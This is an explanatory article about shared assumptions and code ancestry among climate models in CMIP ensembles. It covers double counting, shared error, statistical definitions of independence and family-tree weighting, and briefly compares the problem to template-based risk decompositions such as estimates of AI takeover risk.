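# Shared assumptions and interdependence among models in multi-model ensembles

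## What a multi-model ensemble is and how shared ancestry distorts it

A multi-model ensemble is a set of separately named models that analysts run on the same question to compare or combine the results. Forecasters use ensembles for malaria, crop yields and seasonal weather, but the practice and its problems are best documented in climate science. Tebaldi and Knutti (2007), in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, trace the appeal of ensembles to the assumption that if each group of modellers makes its simplifications independently, the errors should partly cancel and the average should outperform the individual models.

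Modellers copy each other's code, tune to the same observations and read the same papers, so one model's errors become partly predictable from another's. This is called model dependence. People usually want an ensemble to give them confidence where the models agree and a measure of uncertainty where they differ, and model dependence undermines both.

### Climate models and the project that collects them

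*How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes climate models as large computer programs that simulate the physics, chemistry and biology of the atmosphere, land and oceans. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015), in *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble*, write that these programs contain millions of lines of code, and doubt that many people, if any, now understand an entire one. Modellers build each program from components, typically one each for atmosphere, ocean, land surface and sea ice, and couple them so that heat and water pass between them as the simulation runs. Because the components are separate, a group without the staff to write an ocean component can use another group's.

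The program divides the planet into grid cells and computes average conditions for each. Cells have shrunk from tens of degrees across in early models to around a quarter of a degree now, according to Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*. A quarter of a degree is about 28 kilometres at the equator, still wide enough to contain a thundercloud. Modellers represent such small processes with a parameterisation, a formula that estimates their combined effect from large-scale quantities the program computes, such as the cell's temperature and humidity. Some of these formulas have firm theory behind them, but Tebaldi and Knutti concede that the evidence for others is circumstantial and that modellers often choose values because they seem to work.

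The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) gets modelling groups around the world to run the same experiments and makes the output public. Every participating model must complete a common set of runs, called the "entry card". These include a control run under pre-industrial conditions, a run of the historical period, one in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year and one in which it quadruples abruptly. Because the experiments are the same, an analyst can attribute most of the difference between two results to the models themselves and to chance variations in the simulated weather.

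CMIP runs in numbered phases, and its output has been central to every report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The current phase, CMIP7, is the sixth despite its number (RealClimate, *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, 2026), and supports the IPCC report due in 2028 or 2029. CMIP (2026) allowed modelling groups to publish their CMIP7 data from 1 June 2026. By November, speakers at *All things CMIP7* (2026), a seminar held by the European ocean-modelling project EERIE, were discussing results from data that groups had submitted or were about to submit. Because CMIP7 data are so new, studies of dependence still mostly use CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6.

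### What the models are uncertain about

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose structure stays fixed. For example, a modeller who is unsure how fast cloud droplets turn into rain can run the same model many times with different rates. Such a collection of runs is called a perturbed physics ensemble, and Tebaldi and Knutti mention some with on the order of 100,000 simulations.

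Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which processes, variables and relations a model should contain. For example, if a climate model treats the polar ice sheets as fixed in shape, no choice of parameter values will make them shrink. Tebaldi and Knutti argue that structural uncertainty is hard to capture within one model, however widely its parameters are varied, and they give this as the main reason for using several different models.

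Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, separate epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could in principle reduce, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chaos in the climate system itself. Uncertainty about how strongly clouds will amplify warming is epistemic, because better observations and theory would reduce it. Whether a particular winter in the 2080s will be mild in Norway is largely an aleatory uncertainty, because two runs of the same program from almost identical starting states will give different winters. Uncertainties about parameters and about structure are both epistemic.

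Whether two runs count as duplicates depends on which source of uncertainty the analyst is studying. Ten runs of one model from ten starting states sample chance variation in the weather well, but they represent only one set of ideas about how the climate works. An archive such as CMIP holds runs that differ in model, starting state and assumed emissions, and an analyst who counts them all alike mixes up these three sources of uncertainty. Researchers normally handle emissions by fixing a scenario and stating the result as conditional on it, which is why they call it a projection rather than a prediction.

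### Agreement as robustness, spread as probability

Abramowitz and colleagues identify two hopes that researchers have for an ensemble. One is that agreement across the models implies robustness. If all of them project a drier Mediterranean, the drying probably does not depend on a quirk of one model. The other, which they call more ambitious, is that the spread of results approximates a probability.

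Tebaldi and Knutti credit Räisänen and Palmer with first proposing, in 2001, to estimate climate probabilities from a multi-model ensemble. The method weighted 17 models equally and took the probability of an event to be the fraction of models that simulated it. Tebaldi and Knutti apply the same method to a later set of models. Under one emissions scenario, they report a probability of 0.38 that winters in western North America warm by more than 4 °C between 1980–1999 and 2080–2099. The probability falls to 0.11 when the same projections are weighted to favour models close to the observed climate and to the ensemble's own consensus.

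The case for combining models is partly empirical. The IPCC (2007) reported that the average of an ensemble outperforms its individual members, both in seasonal forecasts and in simulations of the present climate. It expected this to hold to the extent that the models' errors are independent, but added that the models share systematic errors.

Some of that success is less informative than it looks. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, points out that an average forecast beats the average accuracy of the forecasts in it as a matter of algebra. Write *xᵢ* for the result of model *i*, *x̄* for the average over the models and *t* for the truth. Then, with squared error as the measure,

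average of (*xᵢ* − *t*)² = (*x̄* − *t*)² + average of (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)².

The last term cannot be negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the typical squared error of a member. This holds even if every model runs one degree too warm. An average that beats the typical model is therefore not evidence that the models are independent.

Tebaldi and Knutti also report that the multi-model mean simulates observed climate better than every single model. This result is more informative because, for any one quantity, it can happen only if some models err high and others low. But modellers have often already used those observations to tune their models, and nobody can yet check projections for 2090 in the same way.

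### An ensemble that nobody designed

CMIP's organisers ask for climate model results from anyone willing to contribute, and who contributes depends on interest, funding and computer time. The resulting collection is therefore not a random sample of the models that people could reasonably have built. Tebaldi and Knutti note that researchers often call such collections "ensembles of opportunity", a phrase that Abramowitz and colleagues find optimistic.

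On Tebaldi and Knutti's account, the sample is therefore neither systematic nor random. If two groups lose their funding and a third joins, the distribution of results can shift from one phase to the next even though knowledge of the climate has not changed.

The ensemble may also be too narrow. Each group submits something like its best guess. Once a model matches the observations, its makers rarely look for other parameter values that would fit the past equally well but give a different future. Tebaldi and Knutti's main example is climate sensitivity, the long-run global warming that a model gives for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The big models in the multi-model sets of the time covered roughly 2.0 to 4.5 °C. Most of a group of studies that used simpler models, perturbed versions of single models and observational evidence found a substantial probability of values above 4.5 °C, perhaps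 up to 6 °C or more. These figures are nearly twenty years old and should not be used as current estimates of sensitivity, but the range across a set of best guesses is still probably a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

Analysts have sometimes narrowed the range further. For its 2001 report, the IPCC dropped two models because their warming was extreme. That may have been sensible, but it made the remaining models agree more closely without anyone having learned anything.

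Manski argues that researchers can't properly screen the models that enter an ensemble because there are no reliable, agreed criteria for doing so. Several dozen groups run models, and historical data have not singled out a best one, so there is no obvious reason to exclude any particular model.

### Double counting and shared error

Dependence among models causes two problems that need different remedies. The first is double counting, the bias that arises when near-copies of one model are each given full weight. The second is shared error, an error or omission common to all the models that therefore does not show up in their spread.

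In an invented example, four models project a region's warming by 2100: A and B give 4 °C, C gives 3 °C and D gives 2 °C. B is the same model as A under another name. All four leave out the carbon that thawing permafrost releases, which would add 1 °C to each result. Each result counts as a vote on whether warming will exceed 3.5 °C.

| How the analyst counts | Results (°C) | Average (°C) | Share above 3.5 °C | Range (°C) |
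|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, one vote each | 4, 4, 3, 2 | 3.25 | 2 of 4 | 2 |
| The copy removed | 4, 3, 2 | 3.0 | 1 of 3 | 2 |
| The copy removed and permafrost carbon added | 5, 4, 3 | 4.0 | 2 of 3 | 2 |

Removing the copy fixes the double counting but leaves the shared error. Here it also moves the average further from the answer that the more complete models would give, because the copy and the missing permafrost happened to bias the average in opposite directions. The range is 2 °C in every row, so an analyst who looked only at the spread could not tell that something was missing. Before permafrost is included, all the models project warming of no more than 4 °C, but their agreement is very weak evidence for that limit because they share the same omission.

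Real archives contain copies that are nearly as obvious. Sanderson and colleagues describe a CMIP5 entry, FIO-ESM, that shares its atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land code with another entry, CCSM4, and adds a parameterisation of ocean surface waves. More than a quarter of the models in their study use some version of the same atmosphere component. They consider it natural to copy what works, since writing a new component takes enormous effort. Stanley (2023), in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*, reports that researchers could sort 167 climate models into 12 families by code ancestry.

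Shared ancestry distorts more than the ensemble average. Agreement on the sign of a change is weaker evidence if half of the agreeing models are related. Sanderson and colleagues also worry about studies that search an ensemble for a correlation between something observable today and something unknown about the future, hoping to use today's observations to narrow the uncertainty. Repeated data points inflate the statistical significance of such a correlation, as photocopied questionnaires would in a survey.

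Models share errors because their developers have much in common. Models with grid cells of similar size leave out similar processes. Groups base their parameterisations on the same theoretical arguments, and if the observations they tune to contain a bias, every model inherits it. Tebaldi and Knutti cite the known tendency of most models to overestimate short-wave radiation at the surface and underestimate long-wave radiation, though they consider it unclear whether this affects projections.

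Dunne and colleagues give a more recent example. Observed trends in sea surface temperature in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean lie at or beyond the edge of the range that CMIP6 models simulate. Researchers cannot yet tell how much of the mismatch arises because the models respond wrongly to greenhouse gases and how much because they underestimate natural swings. Either way, observations were needed to expose the problem, and none exist yet for the later part of this century. Models may also misrepresent or omit processes that nobody has thought of, which Tebaldi and Knutti call "unknown unknowns".

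Many cases fall between the two. A flaw in a popular atmosphere component affects only the models that use it, so their results cluster together and an analyst can treat the cluster as double counting. If every group adopted that component, all the models would share the flaw and comparing them would no longer reveal it.

Adding models solves neither problem. If the errors were independent, the uncertainty about the average would shrink towards zero as the ensemble grew, and many statistical methods assume this. Tebaldi and Knutti describe how Lopez and colleagues fed one such method a growing number of models, and its probability distribution for global warming narrowed steadily. If the extra models had been copies, or if they had all lacked the same process, the added precision would have been spurious. It is harder to say how much independence a method needs, and in what sense, because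 statistical definitions do not apply neatly to programs that should all resemble the same planet.

The same question arises for a risk decomposition, in which somebody estimates the risk of an outcome, such as a takeover by AI systems, by splitting it into steps or factors, estimating each one, and combining the numbers. When several people use the same template, with the same list of steps and the same rule for combining them, their totals may agree because they share the list, and every total will leave out any route to the outcome that the list omits.

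## Deciding what independence should mean for the question at hand

Statisticians call two events A and B independent if learning that B happened doesn't change the probability of A, written P(A|B) = P(A). Applied to climate models, this definition absurdly makes all competent models dependent, because if one has a warm equator and cold poles, the others almost certainly do too. Two perfect models would be as dependent as possible, because they would agree about everything.

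Abramowitz and colleagues ask for independence only where observations do not settle how a process works, or where no model can represent it exactly. Models that all use the standard equations of fluid motion agree for a good reason, so nobody should discount them for it. But observations of thunderclouds are consistent with several parameterisations, and two groups that use the same one have tried only one of the possibilities.

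Independence is hard to establish even for a single process. If two models use different cloud formulas, nobody can say whether the formulas are far apart, because nobody knows how wide the range of defensible formulas is. Comparing the models' results may not help. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that the rest of a model may be insensitive to the formula, in which case very different formulas give much the same climate. A poor formula may also look good because its error cancels another elsewhere in the model. And each model contains a great many formulas, some that its developers copied and some that they wrote themselves. Two models could be near-duplicates for Arctic sea ice and have little in common for the Indian monsoon, so calling them independent doesn't mean much without naming a question.

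Researchers therefore use "independence" in several senses. *From Many to One* (Cressie, Bertolacci and Zammit-Mangion, 2021) lists five kinds of dependence: closeness of outputs, shared ancestry, shared components, related errors and statistical dependence. Related errors matter most to someone combining results, because they determine whether mistakes cancel in an average. But an error is a distance from reality, so the analyst also needs an assumption about where reality lies in relation to the models. Climate researchers have mostly used one of two such assumptions.

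### Truth plus error

In the truth-plus-error picture, each model is reality plus a mistake of its own. If *T* is the true value of some quantity and *mᵢ* is the result of model *i*, then

*mᵢ* = *T* + *eᵢ*,

where the errors *eᵢ* average zero and have nothing to do with each other. Twenty decent thermometers in one bath behave roughly like this. The correlation between any two models' errors is zero. If each error has variance *s*², the average of *n* models has an error variance of *s*²/*n*, so it converges on the truth.

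People often adopt this picture without saying so, as in the case for averaging in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007). Jewson and Hawkins (2018) state the assumption explicitly in *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles*. They assume that the mean of all possible models equals the true future climate, call this the "perfect ensemble assumption" and admit that it may be somewhat optimistic.

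Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, work out what would follow if each model's climate sensitivity were the truth plus an independent error. The 19 CMIP3 models with published values range from 2.1 to 4.4 °C, and under this assumption the true sensitivity would be 3.2 ± 0.3 °C with 95% confidence. Researchers could then narrow this uncertainty as far as they liked by building more models, without faster computers or any new understanding of the climate. Assuming a smaller effective number of independent models does not solve the problem. Even with eight, the chance that all of them fell on the same side of the truth would be 1 in 128, so the range from 2.1 to 4.4 °C would still contain the true value with 99% confidence. Annan and Hargreaves find that unrealistic for models with so many limitations in common.

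The data also count against this picture. The models' errors in simulating the present climate are positively correlated across locations, and the ensemble average remains biased no matter how many models it includes.

### Reality as one more draw

Annan and Hargreaves (2010), in *Reliability of the CMIP3 ensemble*, compared truth plus error with a rival, the statistically indistinguishable picture. Here the models scatter around a centre *M*, and reality is one more point from the same scatter:

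*mᵢ* = *M* + *eᵢ* and *o* = *M* + *eₒ*,

where *o* is the real value and *eₒ* has the same variance *s*² as the models' deviations. In Annan and Hargreaves (2011), *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, *M* stands for the modellers' average belief about the climate. That belief is probably wrong, and the picture assumes that it is wrong by about as much as a typical model differs from it. Adding models pins down *M* and leaves the gap between *M* and reality as it was.

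This interpretation underlies the practice of taking the fraction of models that simulate an event as its probability. For climate sensitivity, the 19 models and reality make 20 values, each equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. The chance that reality lies outside the models' range of 2.1 to 4.4 °C is therefore 2 in 20, which makes that range a 90% interval. The truth-plus-error interpretation gave a 95% interval about a quarter as wide from the same models.

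In this picture the models' errors are correlated even if no group ever copied anything. The error of model *i* is

*mᵢ* − *o* = (*M* + *eᵢ*) − (*M* + *eₒ*) = *eᵢ* − *eₒ*.

The deviations of the models and of reality are unrelated, so each error has variance *s*² + *s*² = 2*s*². The errors of models *i* and *j* have only *eₒ* in common, so their covariance is the variance of *eₒ*, which is *s*². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

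*s*² / 2*s*² = 0.5.

The same thing happens if somebody compares Ann's and Ben's heights with Carl's. If Carl is very tall, both come out short, even though Ann and Ben are unrelated. An analyst who expects a correlation of zero would mistake this effect for copying.

Both pictures are special cases of one formula. If *eₒ* has variance *d*² instead of *s*², the correlation between two models' errors is *d*² / (*d*² + *s*²). With *d* = 0, reality lies at the centre and the correlation is zero, as in truth plus error. With *d* = *s*, the correlation is 0.5. If reality typically lies twice as far from the centre as the models do, it is 0.8. A high correlation across all pairs therefore suggests an error that every model shares, while a much higher correlation in one pair than in the rest more likely reflects copying.

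Annan and Hargreaves test the statistically indistinguishable picture with a rank histogram. For each observed quantity, the analyst sorts the models' values and the observation from low to high and records the observation's rank. With 20 models there are 21 possible ranks, and the observation should land in each about equally often. A hump in the middle of the histogram means that the models' spread is too wide, and peaks at both ends mean that it is too narrow. By this standard CMIP3 was a rather good sample, with a spread that was marginally too wide. That result is weaker evidence because modellers tune to the present climate. However, Annan and Hargreaves report that the picture also fits reconstructions of the last ice age fairly well, which they count as data from outside the sample.

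### Replicate Earths

Abramowitz and colleagues object that the 2010 paper does not make clear what the spread of the models represents. In the 2011 slides, it represents uncertainty about how the climate works. Bishop and Abramowitz, in a 2013 proposal that Abramowitz and colleagues describe, also arrive at a benchmark correlation of 0.5, but they start from chance variation in the weather.

Imagine many copies of the Earth with the same sunlight, volcanic eruptions and greenhouse gases but slightly different starting states. Each copy has its warm and cold years at different times, and their average shows only the response to the eruptions and gases. Bishop and Abramowitz call these copies replicate Earths. The real planet is one of them, and a perfect model would produce others. Over a long enough period, a set of replicate Earths has two properties:

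- The equally weighted average of the others is the best estimate of any one of them.
- The variance across the set at one moment, averaged over time, equals the variance of any one member around the set's average over time.

The idea explains the smoothness of the ensemble average, which truth plus error gets wrong. The ensemble average of global temperature over the twentieth century is much smoother than either the observed record or any single run, because the models' warm and cold years fall at different times and cancel. Abramowitz and colleagues reproduce this with artificial data by drawing 30 series and the "observations" from the same distribution. When they instead build the 30 series by adding independent error to the observations, the average follows the observations closely, including their random ups and downs.

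Replicate Earths differ only by chance, so they leave out epistemic uncertainty. Bishop and Abramowitz partly allow for this by transforming the models' output until the ensemble has the two properties. Annan and Hargreaves criticise them for removing the models' biases before comparing errors, since most people would consider those biases basic to how good a model is and how much it resembles another. In practice, scientists also do not know exactly how large Earth's natural swings are, because they have only one Earth to observe and a fairly short record of it.

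### Independence relative to what an analyst knows

In their 2017 paper Annan and Hargreaves return to the textbook definition and add a condition. A and B are conditionally independent given S if someone who already knows S would learn nothing more about A from B:

P(A|B and S) = P(A|S).

Truth plus error is a claim of this type, with the true climate as S. It implies that someone who knew the true climate could learn nothing about one model's results from another's, which is false because the models share biases. Annan and Hargreaves propose using the outputs of all the models, with the names removed, as S instead.

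Suppose an analyst has a set of unlabelled temperature maps and must guess which one came from MIROC, a Japanese climate model. Without special knowledge, she gives each map the same probability. She then sees a labelled map from the MRI model, which comes from a neighbouring Japanese institute and shares some origins with MIROC. If she now favours the maps that look most like MRI's, she is treating the two models as dependent. If the new map does not change her probabilities, she is treating them as independent.

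Annan and Hargreaves tried this with maps of temperature, precipitation and sea-level air pressure from 25 CMIP3 simulations. These included nine pairs in which both models came from the same modelling centre. For each pair, they took one model as known, ranked the other 24 by similarity to it, and assigned them probabilities in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The other model in the pair typically received a probability of about 0.09, compared with about 0.04 for a blind guess.

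Knowing that two models came from the same centre more than doubled the probability of a correct answer, but for most pairs, the ensemble average was still a slightly better prediction of a model than its sibling was. A blend of 60% average and 40% sibling had an error about 10% smaller than that of the average alone.

An advantage of this approach is that the analyst decides which models are related before looking at their results. In the temperature maps, a model from CNRM, a French research centre, was unusually close to one from GFDL, an American laboratory, although the two have no obvious connection. A method that penalises similarity would give both less weight. Annan and Hargreaves would not, because separate lines of work may have reached similar results by getting something right.

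This definition has limitations. An analyst who knows nothing about the models' history will find them all independent, or, as Annan and Hargreaves put it, "Ignorance implies independence". The calculation does not use observations of the real climate, so it cannot show whether the models are any good or whether they all omit the same process. The maps also came from simulations of the pre-industrial climate, and two models that produce similar maps for that climate may respond differently to greenhouse gases.

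### Exchangeability, a weaker requirement

Statisticians often assume only exchangeability, which is weaker than independence. Quantities are exchangeable if swapping their labels would leave the analyst's probabilities unchanged. For example, tosses of a bent coin are exchangeable but not independent for someone who does not know how bent the coin is. The order of the tosses makes no difference, but a run of heads suggests that the coin favours heads and so raises the probability of heads on the next toss.

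Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019) show in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* that if models scatter around an unknown centre, the covariance between two models' results is the variance of that centre. An analyst who sees one model's result learns something about where the centre is, and therefore about the next model's result.

Exchangeable models can be dependent, but every pair must be equally dependent. The analyst must also have no reason, before seeing any data, to expect one model to do better than another. Near-copies violate the first requirement, so an analyst has to deal with them before using a method that assumes exchangeability. Sansom and colleagues used only a subset of the available models so that their assumptions would hold.

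It is much easier to believe that the models are exchangeable with each other than with the Earth, because climate models share gaps and simplifications that the Earth does not have. The statistically indistinguishable picture assumes that the Earth is exchangeable with them. Sansom and colleagues use a compromise called coexchangeability, in which the Earth has the same relationship to every model but may lie further from the models' centre than the models do, by an amount that the analyst sets with a discrepancy term.

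### Making the choice, and noticing a bad one

An analyst should first specify the quantity of interest, because the error correlation to expect between unrelated models depends on it. In a long-term average of rainfall, chance variation mostly cancels and a perfect model should match the observations. Abramowitz and colleagues suggest that independent models should then have uncorrelated errors. No model could match temperatures year by year, so an error correlation of 0.5 is the better benchmark for those. Annan and Hargreaves apply the statistically indistinguishable picture, and so the 0.5 benchmark, to long-term averages as well, since they expect the modellers' average belief to be wrong for reasons other than weather. Errors in simulations of the present climate are correlated, which supports their view. For long-term averages, 0.5 is therefore a more realistic standard for existing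 models, even though ideal models would have uncorrelated errors.

The next step is to identify the poorly observed processes that affect that quantity. Clouds matter a great deal for climate sensitivity, so two models with the same atmosphere component and different ocean components may count as little more than one model. For a question about deep ocean currents, the same two models may count as closer to two.

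The choice of what independence means can determine whether the ensemble is worth using at all. Jewson and Hawkins asked whether a forecaster of winter rainfall in the United Kingdom should use the average change from 14 models or assume no change. By their criterion, the average is worth using only if it exceeds 0.455 times the uncertainty, measured as the spread of the models after an adjustment for dependence. A higher assumed correlation between models makes the adjusted spread larger. At a correlation of 0.75, the average did not pass the threshold until about 2025, and before then the forecaster would have done better to assume no change. Jewson and Hawkins assumed that correlation, along with lower ones for comparison, rather than measuring it.

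An analyst who wrongly assumes truth plus error will state intervals that are too narrow, and observations will fall outside them far more often than the stated confidence allows. Treating reality as one more draw is wrong if the models share a large error, in which case the correlations between their errors will be well above 0.5 across all pairs. Undetected copies will produce a few pairs with much higher correlations than the others.

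These signs can mislead. Abramowitz and colleagues warn that regional biases can make an ensemble look too narrow in a rank histogram even when its overall spread is adequate. The checks would also miss an error that appears only in a warmer climate, because they all rely on past observations.

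## Tracing shared code, components, data and ideas

An analyst who wants to decide which models are related before looking at their results, as Annan and Hargreaves do, can consult manuals, version histories and published descriptions. Inferring shared code from results is unreliable. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, cite an experiment by Remmers and colleagues, who built hydrological models from interchangeable modules and so knew exactly what each model shared with the others. Even so, Remmers and colleagues could not reconstruct the full family tree from the outputs alone. Kuma and colleagues think the same may partly apply to climate models, which are far more complicated.

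### What models can share

Sometimes a group copies a model's entire code base, gives it a new name and develops it separately, which programmers call forking. Users who see only the new name may assume that the model is entirely independent.

Names can also suggest a relationship that isn't there. CMCC-CESM, an Italian model in CMIP5, sounds like a version of the American Community Earth System Model (CESM). According to IS-ENES3, a European project that supports climate modelling, the "CESM" in its name stands for "Carbon Earth System Model", and its atmosphere component was ECHAM5, a German model. The Italian model's successor in CMIP6, CMCC-ESM2, has no "CESM" in its name but uses an American atmosphere component from the CESM line.

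More often, groups share single components. CSIRO's *ACCESS-CM2* describes an Australian model with an atmosphere component from the UK Met Office and ocean and sea ice components from two American laboratories. The German model AWI-CM has its own ocean component but uses the atmosphere component ECHAM6.3, which the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ) lists for another German model, MPI-ESM.

Two programs can also share ideas without sharing code. A group can read about a new formula for rainfall and write its own version. Kuma and colleagues note that many published parameterisations appear in a variety of models. Other groups inherit a parent model's parameterisations but write their own code for the large-scale movement of air.

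Shared input data are easier to overlook. The IPCC's *Annex II*, which lists the parts of the CMIP6 models, shows that the German model AWI-CM and two Chinese models, BCC-CSM2-MR and CAMS-CSM1-0, all take their aerosols from a ready-made description called MACv2-SP. Aerosols are small airborne particles, many of which cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. If MACv2-SP contained too little aerosol over Asia, all three models would have the same error, even though AWI-CM and BCC-CSM2-MR have no named component in common.

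Observations also enter models through tuning, in which modellers adjust uncertain parameters until the simulation matches some target. If two groups tune their cloud parameters until the planet reflects as much sunlight as satellites measure, their models will agree on reflected sunlight however different their cloud formulas are. But tuning can also make related models differ more. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian climate service, explains that each group has to tune a shared component to work with the rest of its own model, and that this can change the model's behaviour substantially.

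For machine-learned weather models, the training data matter even more, because they largely determine what the model does. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather have different network designs, but their developers trained both on ERA5, a record of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 is a reanalysis, meaning that ECMWF combined observations with its own forecast model to estimate conditions that nobody measured. Where observations are sparse, an error in that forecast model can pass into both networks, even though neither contains any of its code.

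Ideas shared through literature and staff are the hardest to trace. Modellers who change jobs take their habits and opinions with them. An analyst can look for common authors and citations in the papers that describe two models, but these are only weak clues to how much the two groups' thinking overlaps.

### Counting shared components

The simplest way to use such information is to count matches. Boé, in *Interdependency in Multimodel Climate Projections* (2018), did this for four components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice). He used the major version number to decide whether two models had the same component. CLM4 and CLM4.5, two releases of an American land component, therefore counted as the same, but CLM5 would not have.

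Boé then found that the more components two models shared, the closer their results were, both for average climate and for future changes, and both globally and regionally. Even a single shared component generally had a visible effect. Two models that differ in three components out of four may therefore still be partly dependent, so removing only obvious copies from an ensemble may leave some dependence in place.

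Boé could not conclude from the data that any one component mattered more than the others. According to Kuma and colleagues, a study by Steinschneider and colleagues found that the atmosphere was particularly important for how similar two models' projections of temperature and rainfall are. Both results could be right, because a component may matter a great deal for one quantity without standing out across many.

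Analysts can also group models by shared components. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *More accurate quantification of model-to-model agreement* describes how Maher and her co-authors divided CMIP5 models into small sets that each shared an atmosphere component, and treated the models within each set as dependent.

### Following the atmosphere code

Kuma and colleagues looked beyond the current list of components and used publications, CMIP records and modelling centres' websites to trace which model descended from which. The result is the tree of 167 models that Stanley reported on. Of these models, 114 took part in CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6, and the others were ancestors or relatives needed to complete the tree.

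The 2022 draft traces the atmosphere component, especially its parameterisations, because most of the disagreement about climate sensitivity comes from clouds. A family consists of all models descended from the same oldest ancestor. The draft lists 14 families, from 38 institutes and 15 countries, while Kuma (2023), a presentation abstract with the same title, lists 12 main families.

The families differ enormously in size. Three of them supplied about 70% of the model runs in CMIP6, up from 52% in CMIP5 and 50% in CMIP3:

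- CCM, which began as an American model with public code, supplied 32 runs.
- ECMWF, whose code many European centres can license, supplied 27.
- HadAM, from the UK Met Office, supplied 12.

Here a run means a version of a model with its own resolution or configuration, so repeats from different starting states do not count. Models with private code, such as Canada's CanAM and Russia's INM, have few relatives outside their own centres. The size of a family therefore depends partly on who could get the code, which makes it a weaker measure of the code's quality.

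Kuma and colleagues used the tree to calculate two kinds of weights. Family weighting gives every family the same total and divides it equally among the family's models. Code weighting gives the oldest ancestors equal totals and passes the weight down the tree branch by branch. If an ancestor belongs to the ensemble, it keeps one share and each branch below it gets an equal share; otherwise, all of its weight goes to those branches. Versions of the same model split their share equally, as do configurations of the same version.

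Suppose an ensemble has six models. F has no relatives, A is the parent of B and C, and C is the parent of D and E. Family weighting gives F half of the total and each of the others a tenth. Code weighting also gives F half, but it splits the other half equally among A, B and C's branch, so A and B each get a sixth of the total, and C, D and E each get an eighteenth. If F gives a climate sensitivity of 3 °C and the other five give 5 °C, the plain average is about 4.7 °C and both weighted averages are 4 °C.

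Average sensitivity rose from 3.30 °C in the CMIP5 models to 3.78 °C in CMIP6, and Kuma and colleagues asked how much of this increase came from uneven family sizes. They used effective climate sensitivity, which researchers estimate from about 150 simulated years because the climate would take thousands to settle. They also compared feedbacks, the processes that amplify or dampen warming. Cloud feedback is positive when changes in clouds add to the warming, and researchers measure it in energy per square metre for each degree of warming.

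The draft gives these differences between the two phases, with feedbacks in milliwatts per square metre per degree and forcing (the energy imbalance that doubled carbon dioxide causes) in milliwatts per square metre.

| CMIP6 average minus CMIP5 average | Equal weight for every run | Code weights |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity (°C) | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Total cloud feedback | 77 | −47 |
| Cloud feedback, sunlight only | 145 | −74 |
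| Cloud feedback, heat radiation only | −70 | 27 |
| Net feedback | 61 | −113 |
| Forcing from doubled carbon dioxide | 114 | 186 |

Weighting by code almost removes the gap in sensitivity between the phases. It also shrinks the differences in cloud feedback, but reverses their sign. Across six basic feedbacks, the typical difference between the phases falls from 67 to 37. Weighting by family gives about the same result. Weighting by institute raises the typical difference to 92, and weighting by country raises it to 82, probably because models from different institutes and countries share code.

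However, weighting by code widens the differences between CMIP5 and CMIP6 in net feedback and in forcing. With these weights, CMIP6 has a more strongly stabilising net feedback than CMIP5, which lowers its sensitivity, and a larger forcing, which raises it. The two ensembles therefore agree on sensitivity partly because these differences cancel.

The draft may also overstate the effect. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's summary of the published article reports that the weights lower the average sensitivity in CMIP6 by about 0.25 °C and hardly change it in CMIP5, which would close roughly half of the gap. Closing the gap would not prove that the weights are right, because modellers changed how they represent clouds between the two phases, and those changes may explain some of the increase. It is safer to conclude that a few large model families can shift an ensemble average by a good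 fraction of the difference between two generations of models.

Ancestry predicts behaviour better in some families than in others. All six HadAM models in the CMIP6 comparison were more sensitive than average and had very similar feedbacks, while all five models in the family descended from a University of California, Los Angeles, model were less sensitive than average. Such tendencies often lasted from CMIP5 to CMIP6. But the 17 CCM models and 14 ECMWF models had sensitivities spread widely on both sides of the average, so treating all 17 CCM models as copies of one model would ignore real differences between them.

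Family weighting gave each of the ten families in the comparison a tenth of the weight. The CanAM family had only one model, which received the full tenth, while a typical CCM model received about 0.6%. If the CanAM model were poor, its error would count as much as those of 17 CCM models combined. Kuma and colleagues acknowledge that weighting for diversity can give outliers too much influence, and that penalising related models can also penalise a model that others copied because it was good.

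### Gaps in the record

Kuma and colleagues could establish that one model descended from another, but they did not try to measure how much of the parent's code remained, because few climate models have public source code. Some models in the same family may share almost no code.

CNRM-CM6-1, a French model in the ECMWF family, is an example of how much a model can change between versions. Voldoire (2019) reports that its developers fully revised the parameterisations in the atmosphere and land components. They also moved the other components to newer versions, but made only limited changes to those parameterisations. An analyst could not tell from the version numbers alone which updates were substantial.

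Abramowitz and colleagues make the same criticism of Boé's rule, because modelling centres probably do not number their versions consistently. For example, the rule would treat the ocean components of ACCESS-CM2 (MOM5) and BCC-CSM2-MR (MOM4) as different, although both belong to the same series.

Researchers also have to decide how far back to trace shared ancestry. CCM and ECMWF have a common ancestor, but Kuma and colleagues made what they call a subjective choice to count them as two families, because they split in the 1980s and had since become very large and diverse. The CMIP6 comparison had ten equally weighted families, so CCM and ECMWF together received 20% of the weight. As a single family they would have received about 11%, reducing the influence of their 31 models by almost half.

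A family tree also does not separate well-tested physics, which models can share without being given less weight, from choices that observations have not settled. Abramowitz and colleagues add that even an analyst with a complete history would not know how to adjust an ensemble for it, beyond choosing which simulations to include.

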